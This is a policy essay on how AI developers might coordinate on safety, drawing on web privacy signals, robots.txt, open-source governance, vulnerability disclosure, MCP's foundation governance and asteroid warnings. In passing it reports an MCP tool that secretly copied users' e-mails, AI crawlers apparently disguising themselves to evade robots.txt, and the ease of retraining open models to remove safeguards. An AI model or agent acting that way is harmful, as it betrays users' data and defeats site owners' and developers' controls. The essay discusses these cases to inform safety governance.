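The AI agent protocol MCP may already have a similar problem. In April 2026, when MCP was 17 months old, the security firm OX Security showed that a common way of starting an MCP server passes a command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the settings may be able to run any code. One proposed fix, starting only verified servers, would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trusted and that application developers are responsible for safeguards.

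### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Safety signals among AI developers would sometimes be harder to establish than encryption, because the sender would be asking a rival to give something up. People have tried such requests on the Web several times.

In 2011 Mozilla added a Do Not Track setting to its Firefox browser. When a user switched it on, the browser sent every website a request not to track that user. Other browsers followed. But advertising companies made money from tracking, no law required them to stop, and users couldn't see whether they had. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the Web's main standards body, argued for years over what "tracking" meant. After Microsoft decided in 2012 to switch the setting on by default, advertisers objected that they need not respect a preference the user had never expressed. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose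 how they responded to the signal, but a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. The working group closed in 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting in 2025.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same thing, but it has legal backing. California gives its residents the right to tell a business not to sell or share their personal data, and the state's rules require businesses to treat the signal as a use of that right. In August 2022 the state's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with Sephora, a cosmetics chain that had allegedly ignored the signal, among other failings. Tying the signal to a legal right also helped clarify what it meant, because the law had already defined what a business must stop doing.

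### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

In 1994 the Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a text file in which a website owner asks crawlers to avoid certain pages. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* explains that the file was an informal request and could not block a crawler that ignored it. Search engines had some reason to comply, since they sent visitors to the sites they crawled and needed the owners' goodwill. AI companies send back far fewer visitors, and many owners have turned against their crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), in April 2023 restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the web collections it cites. A year later they covered more than 5% of that text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

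*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were more likely to obey a robots.txt request to slow down than one to stay away altogether. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied almost as often as search-marketing firms' crawlers, which was more than the researchers had expected. Earlier work summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also found that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and that some apparent violations came from bots using a false name.

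TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, reports much worse behaviour. In its data for the last quarter of 2025, reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, 30% of AI bot visits went against explicit robots.txt rules. The figure was 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. But OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to this bot, because a person requested the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own page-fetcher, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the company's policy, so part of the gap is a disagreement about what the rules cover.

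Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reports that only 0.15% of about a billion requests by four large companies' crawlers were for robots.txt files. This figure is also weak evidence that the crawlers broke the rules, because a crawler that read the file once and then fetched 666 permitted pages would produce the same ratio.

Some website owners no longer rely on crawlers to honour their requests. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get round robots.txt and now blocks it. Perplexity disputes the accusation. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare was to block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising for every new domain on its network. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* reports that Britain's competition authority has told Google to let publishers keep their content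 out of its AI search features.

### The IETF's attempt at a better signal

Robots.txt covers only which pages a crawler may fetch, so a crawler that obeys it may still use what it collects in ways the site's owner dislikes. In January 2025 the IETF chartered a group to define signals for how AI companies may use content, and asked it to finish by August. The group warned in *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) that a preference would not be legally enforceable on its own or enforced by technical means.

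The IETF group made its last call for objections in September 2025 and got fundamental ones. Participants pointed out that AI is a technique, so opting out of "AI" is like opting out of a programming language. Search engines, translation and tools for disabled readers all use AI. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that owners care what their content is used for, so the editors proposed new terms for training a model, generating output and search. The group gave itself another year. By March 2026 it had removed many of the contentious terms, but its minutes record that it got little done between meetings. It also missed the new deadline. The September 2026 draft of the vocabulary states that it reflects no consensus, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes*.

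### A red cross for computers

The red cross and red crescent mark hospitals, ambulances and aid workers that the laws of war protect. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants an equivalent for computer systems, so that military hackers don't attack a hospital's network by mistake. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* describes the proposed emblem as a set of cryptographic certificates that other computers can recognise.

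*Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, Basin and Vignati, 2024) sets out an unusual requirement. Attackers must be able to check for the emblem without revealing that they are looking for targets, or they will not check at all. *DIEM* (Ermert) reports that a dispute over how narrowly to limit who may carry the emblem delayed the start of the IETF's work in 2024. The IETF has since set up a working group, which was still drafting its requirements in July 2026. ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) also lists a resolution by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent and a pledge from a group of technology companies.

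The law already forbids attacks on hospitals, with or without an emblem. A digital emblem would help an armed force that wants to obey the law but can't tell which server belongs to a hospital. It wouldn't deter criminal gangs, and might help them find hospitals to extort.

### What AI developers could take from this

The main difficulty with incident warnings is getting developers to send them. The history of HTTPS suggests making it easy to send them, for instance with free software that drafts a report from an agent's logs, and making it more awkward not to. Large customers might ask why a developer has never filed a report, much as browsers began to warn users about HTTP sites.

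A request to halt a test or a training run is closer to Do Not Track, because the receiver loses by complying and can usually ignore the request without being noticed. The receiver can also dispute what the request covers, as OpenAI does with pages that a user has asked for. For example, a developer might claim that a halt on "training" does not cover an evaluation in which the model happens to learn. Such a request would need backing from a law or from a gatekeeper like Cloudflare that can refuse service. Cloud providers are the obvious gatekeepers, but Google and Microsoft are also AI developers and would sometimes have to enforce a halt against themselves.

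The lesson from RPKI also applies to warnings. A developer can sign a warning to prove who sent it, but the signature is of little use if the receivers have nobody on duty to check it and no plan for responding.

### Are a few large developers easier to coordinate?

One reply is that the Web has millions of site owners and tens of thousands of networks, while frontier AI has perhaps ten developers, few enough to meet in one room. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer that ignores a rival's request can expect the rival to ignore its own later. A website owner can't retaliate against a crawler in this way. Even RPKI benefited a good deal when a few large carriers began to discard invalid routes around 2020, because thousands of smaller networks get their routes from them.

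Events in October 2026 support the reply. After the IETF's group argued for 21 months, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a short draft for a single robots.txt entry that sites could use to opt out of AI training by every participating company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they planned to honour it, as Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports. Anthropic had already begun building support for it.

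The companies agreed quickly partly because the agreement requires so little of them. Nobody will check whether they comply. A site without the entry counts as having no objection, and the entry does not affect text that the companies have already collected. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, told Digiday that none of them had promised to stop buying data from third parties that ignore the signal. The companies also interpret the signal differently. Google plans to apply the opt-out to some of the live answers in its Gemini apps as well as to training, while Microsoft keeps the two separate. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that OpenAI's description of the training the opt-out covers sounds narrower than the draft's. Meta has praised the idea without committing to it.

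The publishers were not party to the agreement, and Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, accused the companies of using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft. A small group can settle on a standard faster, but it tends to choose one that suits its members. It can also fail when its members have something to lose. Do Not Track failed even though a handful of companies dominated online advertising in the 2010s.

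Having only a few parties to coordinate also helps less when every one of them must comply. HTTPS protects visitors to the websites that use it, even if 5% of websites don't. But if nine out of ten developers respect a halt on a dangerous kind of training, the tenth can still cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent.

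## How do open-source communities govern themselves, and where does that break down?

Much of the software that runs the internet's protocols is open source, which means anyone may read, use, change and redistribute its code. Its developers often work for rival companies or as volunteers, and no authority can direct them all. They still agree on what goes into each release, and they sometimes work together in secret to fix dangerous flaws by a deadline. AI developers would have to do something similar to deal with a shared danger.

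### How a project works

An open-source project publishes its code, so anyone can copy it, fix a fault and send the change to the project's maintainers, who accept it, reject it or ask for improvements. A few developers control the system that stores each version, so they largely decide what goes into the next release, as Schweik and English (2013) point out in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*.

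A licence sets out what others may do with the code. In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman wrote the General Public License (GPL), which lets people use, study, change and pass on a program. If they distribute a changed version, they must publish its code on the same terms, a rule called copyleft. Other licences let a company keep its changes private. Many large projects also have a foundation, a non-profit that manages the project's money and name but may leave technical decisions to the maintainers.

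The right to fork a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately, limits the maintainers' power. In late 2014, several leading developers of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, were unhappy with how the company Joyent managed it and started a fork called io.js. Within a year the two versions had merged under a new foundation, and a committee of contributors took charge of the technical decisions. The developers won this change without a vote or a court ruling because Joyent could not stop them from leaving with the code.

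A fork does not automatically get the original's name, its users or the people who understand its code. A threat to fork is therefore serious only if enough contributors would join the fork.

### Which projects survive?

Famous projects such as Linux make open source look more successful than it is. Schweik and English examined 174,333 projects on SourceForge, then the leading host for open-source software, as they stood in 2009. They counted a project as successful if it had produced three meaningful releases and was useful to at least a few people.

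| State of the project in 2009 | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 39% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 31% |
| Successful | 14% |
| Still active, too early to tell | 17% |

Some of these projects were student exercises that nobody meant to continue. But even among projects that had made a release and had a clear outcome, just under a third succeeded.

Before the first release, projects did better when their leaders put in a lot of work and set clear goals. Afterward, the best predictors of success were the number of downloads and the number of bug reports from users. A model built on these and similar factors correctly classified 448 of 500 later-stage projects as successes or failures. Schweik and English conclude that a large user community helps cause success, but their definition of success already includes some use of the software, so part of the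 link with downloads was to be expected.

Most projects had between one and three developers. Financial backing was associated with success after the first release, but trust among the developers made no measurable difference. *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons* (Schweik, 2013), a summary of the same research, advises leaders to keep rules few and informal until the team grows. Successful projects also tended to offer small tasks that a volunteer could finish in a spare hour. People who design an incident report for AI developers could likewise keep the form short.

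### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had long managed without ruining them. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she disputes the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than users do. She also reports laboratory experiments in which people took less from a shared resource once they could talk to one another, even though nothing bound them to what they said. A phone call between two developers in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore help more than game theory predicts. However, laboratory stakes are tiny, and the participants don't answer to shareholders or generals.

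*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists eight conditions that Ostrom found lasting arrangements tended to meet. The table applies them to open-source projects and to a shared safety rule for AI developers.

| Condition | Open-source project | Safety rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Anyone may use the code, but few can change the official version | Clear for the known developers, not for secret ones |
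| Benefits in proportion to costs | Often not, since companies rely on unpaid work | No, since one developer's restraint benefits all |
| Users can help change the rules | Usually one leader decides, but others can fork | Depends on who writes the rule |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Anyone can inspect the changes | Most training happens in private |
| Penalties that start small | Maintainers can reject work, then withdraw access | Rivals can withhold information, but little else |
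| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Public discussion | Few so far |
| Governments let users organise | Yes, and copyright law supports the licences | Competition law may restrict joint limits |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | Projects within foundations | Companies within states |

Open-source projects often fail one of these conditions. Schweik and English found that most projects, whether successful or abandoned, had a "benevolent dictator", a leader who makes the main decisions. This may work because contributors can leave with a copy of the code, so they have less need of a vote than fishermen who depend on a shared lake.

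People also can't use up code the way they can use up fish. The scarce resource is the maintainers' time, which users can exhaust by sending requests and bug reports without helping with the work.

### How to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is probably the community practice closest to coordination on a catastrophic risk. Researchers use it when they find a security flaw that criminals could exploit if they learned of it before a fix was ready.

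1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers or the manufacturer. If many products share the flaw, the finder may go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The recipients confirm the flaw and obtain an identification number for it, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.
3. Everyone involved agrees to an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw secret.
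4. The makers of the affected products write and test patches. They may show each other their work.
5. On an agreed day, they all publish their patches and a warning.
6. Users install the patches. The finder may hold back the technical details until they have had time to do so.

Each party has reasons to cooperate. A manufacturer that leaks an undisclosed flaw endangers its own customers and may not hear about the next one. The finder gets public credit and can threaten to publish if a manufacturer delays. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, normally gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if they have not. This if-then commitment is believable because the team loses little by carrying it out, although the manufacturer's customers may suffer.

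### The 2008 repair of the name system

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System that could have let criminals redirect visitors from almost any website to a fake one. The flaw was in the protocol, so most manufacturers' products had it. On 31 March, sixteen engineers from competing companies and open-source projects met privately at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a fix.

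Microsoft, Cisco, the maintainers of the popular open-source name server BIND and others released their patches together on 8 July. They had chosen a fix that revealed little about the flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he gave a talk in August, but one of them guessed what it was, and a security firm's blog briefly published the details on 21 July. Attack software appeared within days. According to Kaminsky, 86% of the people who tested their name servers on his website in the first days after the release were still at risk, and the share had fallen to 52% by 24 July.

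The engineers kept the vulnerability secret for more than three months, and it became public less than two weeks after they published the patches. A larger group, or one that needed years to find a fix, would have found it much harder to keep the secret.

The patch made forged answers much harder to pass off but did not rule them out. DNSSEC is a more complete fix but has spread far more slowly. Unlike a DNSSEC signature, the patch protected a company's own users immediately, whatever other companies did. Everyone at the Microsoft meeting also wanted the flaw gone, whereas a private meeting about a limit on AI training would include people who would gain by breaking the limit while the others kept it.

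### Heartbleed and the unpaid bill

Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. A large share of secure websites used OpenSSL, and the flaw put roughly half a million of them at risk of exposing passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been in public view for two years.

OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The companies that relied on it were in the same position as the ten developers with the safety restraint, since each would benefit if someone else paid for the work. After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others put money into a fund for neglected projects, run by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. They paid only after a very public failure, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

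Disclosure went less smoothly than in 2008. Two teams had found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL's developers published the patch earlier than planned because they feared a leak. Some large companies had advance notice, while others, including Yahoo, learned of the flaw when the public did. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD then forked the library and removed much of its old code, but most websites stayed with OpenSSL.

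### The xz backdoor and borrowed trust

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that some logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years, earned a share in running the project, and then added the backdoor. The original maintainer was a volunteer who had been doing nearly all the work alone. Freund caught the backdoor before it reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies use.

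Schweik and English found that about half of the successful projects with several developers included people in both North America and Europe. Schweik adds that many such colleagues had never met. Open source could hardly have grown as it did without collaboration between strangers, but this also means that a project may not know who its maintainers are. Public code helped Freund find the backdoor once he was suspicious, but nobody had spotted it during review.

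Tools for AI agents have a similar weakness. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial tool that connected agents to the e-mail service Postmark through MCP. It went through 15 versions without trouble before its developer made it secretly copy users' e-mails to an outside server. In a group of AI developers, several years of good conduct would likewise be weak evidence that a member would keep to the agreement if it expected to gain most from a single breach.

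### A world catalogue with one customer

The identification numbers used in disclosure come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999 with US government funding. By April 2025 it had been the *de facto* global standard for 25 years, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

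That month, MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million. Without it, MITRE would have added no new flaws to the catalogue, and the website would eventually have closed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract that evening. Several members of the catalogue's board announced a non-profit to take it over, arguing that a resource used worldwide should not depend on a single government. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that others began to set up rival systems.

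Forking is a poor remedy here. Anyone could have copied the old records, which MITRE promised to leave online, but the catalogue is useful because a flaw has the same number everywhere, and competing catalogues could give the same flaw different numbers. Like the root of the domain name system, a shared register needs someone to maintain it and someone to fund that work.

CISA has since said it will continue the funding, but even the catalogue's board can't see the terms of the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that supporters planned to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill. That would make the arrangement more secure and tie it more closely to one government. Officials warned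 against rules that would be too rigid to let the programme adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

The workload is also growing. ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) counts more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year, largely because researchers now use AI to look for flaws. Some of the resulting reports look credible but are worthless, and people have to check them all. A shared register of AI incidents, such as the SAFE incident exchange, could likewise depend on a single sponsor and receive too many reports.

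### Who controls the Model Context Protocol?

Anthropic has already given a shared protocol, MCP, to an open-source foundation. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP and one project each from OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation has since accepted three more projects.

The foundation's top membership tier, platinum, consists of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each of which paid $350,000, according to The Stack. Bucknall and colleagues found that the charter allows no more than eight platinum members, so no other company can join that tier unless a member leaves or the foundation changes its charter. All eight are American, and a Chinese developer could currently join only at a lower tier.

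Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members* describes the foundation's rapid growth. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, the gold members share one seat, and the lower tiers get none. As a result, eight of the 146 members hold eight of the nine board seats. They also hold every seat on the technical committee.

During a three-year start-up period, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, new rules, new projects or an increase in the number of platinum members. Any one of them can therefore keep the present arrangement in place until about the end of 2028.

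The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write the protocol, not the foundation's board. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* promised that each project would keep full control of its technical direction and that MCP's maintainers would stay the same. Two lead maintainers have the final say and hold their posts for life, and six core maintainers work under them. All of them work for the foundation's eight platinum member companies. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance rules, so contributors who want elections would have to persuade the two people whose lifetime posts those elections could end. At the IETF, by contrast, a randomly drawn committee chooses the leaders, and participants can petition to have them removed.

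Other foundations under the Linux Foundation share power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation looks after Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a popular toolkit for building AI models.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
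| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other board seats | None | Two committee chairs and two elected developers | One for associate members and one for the technical council |
| Can contributors replace a project's leaders? | Not in MCP | In Kubernetes, through elections to two-year terms | In PyTorch, a large majority of core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer |

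The Cloud Native Computing Foundation also lists neutrality as a value in its charter and has a separate board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. A similar board for AI safety might give seats to hospitals, banks or governments that would suffer from an incident.

The Agentic AI Foundation says it records its technical committee's meetings and lets anyone attend as an observer. But *Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the public can watch the process but has no standing in it and no way to challenge a decision. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or delay safety features their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing their power.

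Dissatisfied developers could fork MCP, but a protocol is much harder to fork than a program. In the ten-developer example, each developer gains 2 from every other user of a common format. If five developers left for an incompatible fork, each would lose 10 by losing contact with the five who stayed, so they would be better off only if the fork's improvements were worth more than 10 to each of them. Many of the companies with the resources to support a rival to MCP already support MCP.

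### Could concentrated control make a protocol safer?

Bucknall and colleagues admit that a small group might protect users better than a large one, because it can put security first without persuading everyone who would bear the cost. A large group might get stuck on a protocol used by thousands of companies, as the Do Not Track working group did.

MCP's history gives this argument some support. In March 2025 the protocol gained an optional way for a server to check who could use it. The method was hard to set up correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that tested servers requiring authorisation and found a fault in the authorisation of 96.6% of them. The maintainers moved to a different approach in November, eight months after introducing the first, which is quick compared with most internet standards. But they kept the old method as a fallback so that existing connections would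 still work, and they could not make thousands of server owners follow the new specification.

Concentrated control also doesn't guarantee that leaders will choose safety. The people running MCP's official list of servers put off some security measures, including source code scans, until later versions. When OX Security proposed a stricter way of starting servers, Anthropic left the safeguards to application developers. Both choices may have been reasonable, but contributors who disagreed could not replace the people who made them. PyTorch's rule seems a fair compromise because a strong leader can act quickly, but the other maintainers can still remove them.

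### A safety rule that anyone can fork

The right to fork protects users from a bad maintainer because they can take the code and leave, but it also lets people avoid safety rules they dislike. If the maintainers of an agent program limit what the agent may do without permission, anyone can publish a version that removes the limit. For most software this does little harm, since people who prefer the safer version can keep using it, but a rule against a catastrophic risk fails if even one capable party abandons it.

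Under copyleft, a rule can carry over to every fork, because anyone who distributes a changed version has to accept the same terms. But copyright holders enforce those terms in court, so copyleft relies on the authority of the state. Under the usual definition, an open-source licence also cannot restrict what people use the software for. Some AI developers publish models under licences that ban harmful uses, but the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

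A published AI model is also harder to repair than published code. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once, which is faster than any open-source patch. Once it has released the weights, it can offer a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have. Old copies of faulty code stay in circulation too, but most users install the patch because the flaw puts them at risk, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the dangerous version. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and researchers have shown repeatedly that this takes little effort compared with training the original model.

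Outside researchers learn a good deal from open models, and supporters of open weights can argue that publication helps outsiders find problems, as public code helped Freund find the xz backdoor. But a hidden fault in a model may survive a lot of inspection, because nobody can yet read billions of weights and see what they do, as Freund could with code.

Coordinated disclosure would therefore be most useful before a release. A developer that found a dangerous ability in a new model could privately warn others that were about to publish similar models. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the embargo could last until manufacturers had patched the flaws it found. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, there might be no patch to wait for. The developers would then have to keep the embargo indefinitely, whereas the engineers in 2008 knew they had to stay silent only until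 July.

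## Where do shared protocols already help against large-scale dangers?

Astronomers, rival navies and competing DNA manufacturers all use shared protocols against large-scale dangers. Astronomers have the easiest task, because no country gains by hiding an asteroid. Navies and manufacturers can gain by ignoring a rule or a message, and their protocols have a more mixed record.

### How astronomers warn of an asteroid

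The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories, space agencies and independent astronomers. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025 (IAWN, 2025), and Russian and Chinese astronomers attended its meeting that month. A sister body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), brings together about 20 space agencies, including China's, to plan missions that could study or deflect an asteroid. The UN endorsed both bodies in 2013, but neither can give orders to a government.

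They agreed on three triggers, which SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out.

| Expected response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments start to prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts to plan missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

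The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. The 20-metre threshold is low because the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,500 people, even though it was only about 18 metres across.

The warning follows a short form that gives the chance of impact, the date, the regions at risk, the asteroid's size, the likely damage and when to expect new information. Three centres check the numbers: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS. Each calculates the orbit by its own method from observations that telescopes around the world send to a common clearing house, the Minor Planet Center.

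### Asteroid 2024 YR4, date by date

The network had only practised its warning until a telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs what followed for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 e-mails. The percentages in the table are the estimated chances that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

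| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | The telescope reports the asteroid, and others confirm it within hours |
| 31 December | Below 1% | NASA's orbit centre alerts the agency's planetary defence office |
| 8 January 2025 | Below 1% | Wildfires close the Californian laboratory that houses NASA's orbit centre, and an analyst carries on from Idaho |
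| About 21 January | 0.5% to 0.99% | The three centres' estimates differ |
| 27 January | 1.2% | All three centres agree that the chance has passed 1% |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notifies other US agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN's space office |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN office informs all member states |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides that it is too early to act |
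| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG meets again and still considers mission planning premature |
| 18 February | 2.3% to 3.1% | The estimates peak |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations rule out most of the paths that hit Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN sends the all-clear |

IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) puts the fall below 1% a day later, on 21 February. Kofler, who handles asteroid warnings at the UN's space office, confirms in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard* that no earlier asteroid had met the criteria for notifying all member states.

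The estimated chance of impact rose for seven weeks although the asteroid was never on course to hit Earth. Astronomers could narrow its position in December 2032 only to a long, thin band that included Earth. If every position in the band is equally likely and the band is 80 times as long as Earth is wide, the chance of a hit is 1.25%. New observations shorten the band, which raises the chance as long as Earth stays inside it. At 32 Earth-widths, the chance is 3.1%. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing.

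Governments that receive an asteroid warning need to know that the estimated chance of impact can rise before an all-clear, or they will mistake a rising estimate for a growing danger. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 warnings issued at a 1% chance will end in an all-clear. An asteroid at 1.3% has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%, since one in ten of those that reach 10% should hit Earth. The warning from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), told governments that the chance might climb to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely drop back below 1%.

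IAWN also decided on 4 February that it would send governments another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April. Governments that received nothing before then therefore knew the chance was still roughly between 1% and 10%, which avoids the generals' problem of not knowing how to interpret a missing message.

### What went wrong, and what nobody tested

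The early alerts did not reach everyone who could have helped. Radar can measure an orbit very precisely, but the asteroid was within range of NASA's only suitable radar until about 29 December at the latest, and nobody had yet confirmed that it deserved special attention. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of don't usually check the list of risky ones, and users of a NASA infrared telescope in Hawaii missed their chance to observe this one because they had not heard about it. By April 2025 NASA was testing an automatic alert on another asteroid.

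The data standard was also not fully adopted. About a fifth of the observations arrived in an old format with no field for measurement error, so the orbit centres had to exclude some of the data or give it less weight. A newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the places at risk with extra countries included, and other papers copied the mistake.

SMPAG should arguably have started planning missions under its own criteria, because the asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across and its chance of impact was over 1%. The group decided instead to monitor the asteroid and reassess around the end of April. Borzych describes the criteria as guidance rather than orders and says that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting. The decision turned out well, but it was a gamble. A NASA team calculated that a scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025, but the team's leader said that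 nobody could currently get one ready so fast. Waiting three months would have left even less time to prepare.

The coordinated response in 2025 that Mineur and colleagues mention consisted of messages, meetings and a lot of telescope time. The parties kept their if-then commitment to warn, which required few resources, and treated the more demanding commitment to plan missions as a matter of judgement.

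The warning was easy to trust because hiding or inventing an asteroid is close to impossible. At least 63 observatories and other instruments tracked 2024 YR4, and Japan's space agency ran its own calculations and got similar results. Governments' interests would differ more if somebody had to deflect an asteroid. The regions at risk stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The United States, the first country to move an asteroid in a test, lay outside them. A push that was too weak could shift the impact from one country to another. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that a legal group was working on who must act, who would be liable and who should decide. The funding for its coordinator had run out the previous August, and the chair was looking for more.

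The triggers also cover only impacts on Earth. By June 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, but neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Astronomers tracked it anyway. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that their observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out a lunar impact in February 2026.

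An asteroid of this size could have devastated a city but not the world. The case is good evidence that rival states will share a warning about a common natural danger, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would agree on what to do next.

### A line between Moscow and Washington

Rival militaries have things to hide, but they too began to adopt shared protocols after a near-disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963. Each side sent typed text in its own language, because speech is easier to mishear or mistranslate. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

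The hotline agreement has hardly any trigger, since it reserves the line for emergencies but lets each leader decide what counts as one. It doesn't specify what a message must contain, and the only response it requires is prompt delivery to the other head of government. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so both sides knew the line worked, but nobody could check whether a leader's message was true.

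Leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson wrote to Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help it. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Leaders could use the hotline to correct an honest misunderstanding quickly, but they could use it just as easily to send threats and false excuses.

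### Signals between warships

American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s, and their crews often tried to unnerve one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. These encounters risked ships and lives, and a collision could have started a larger fight that neither government wanted.

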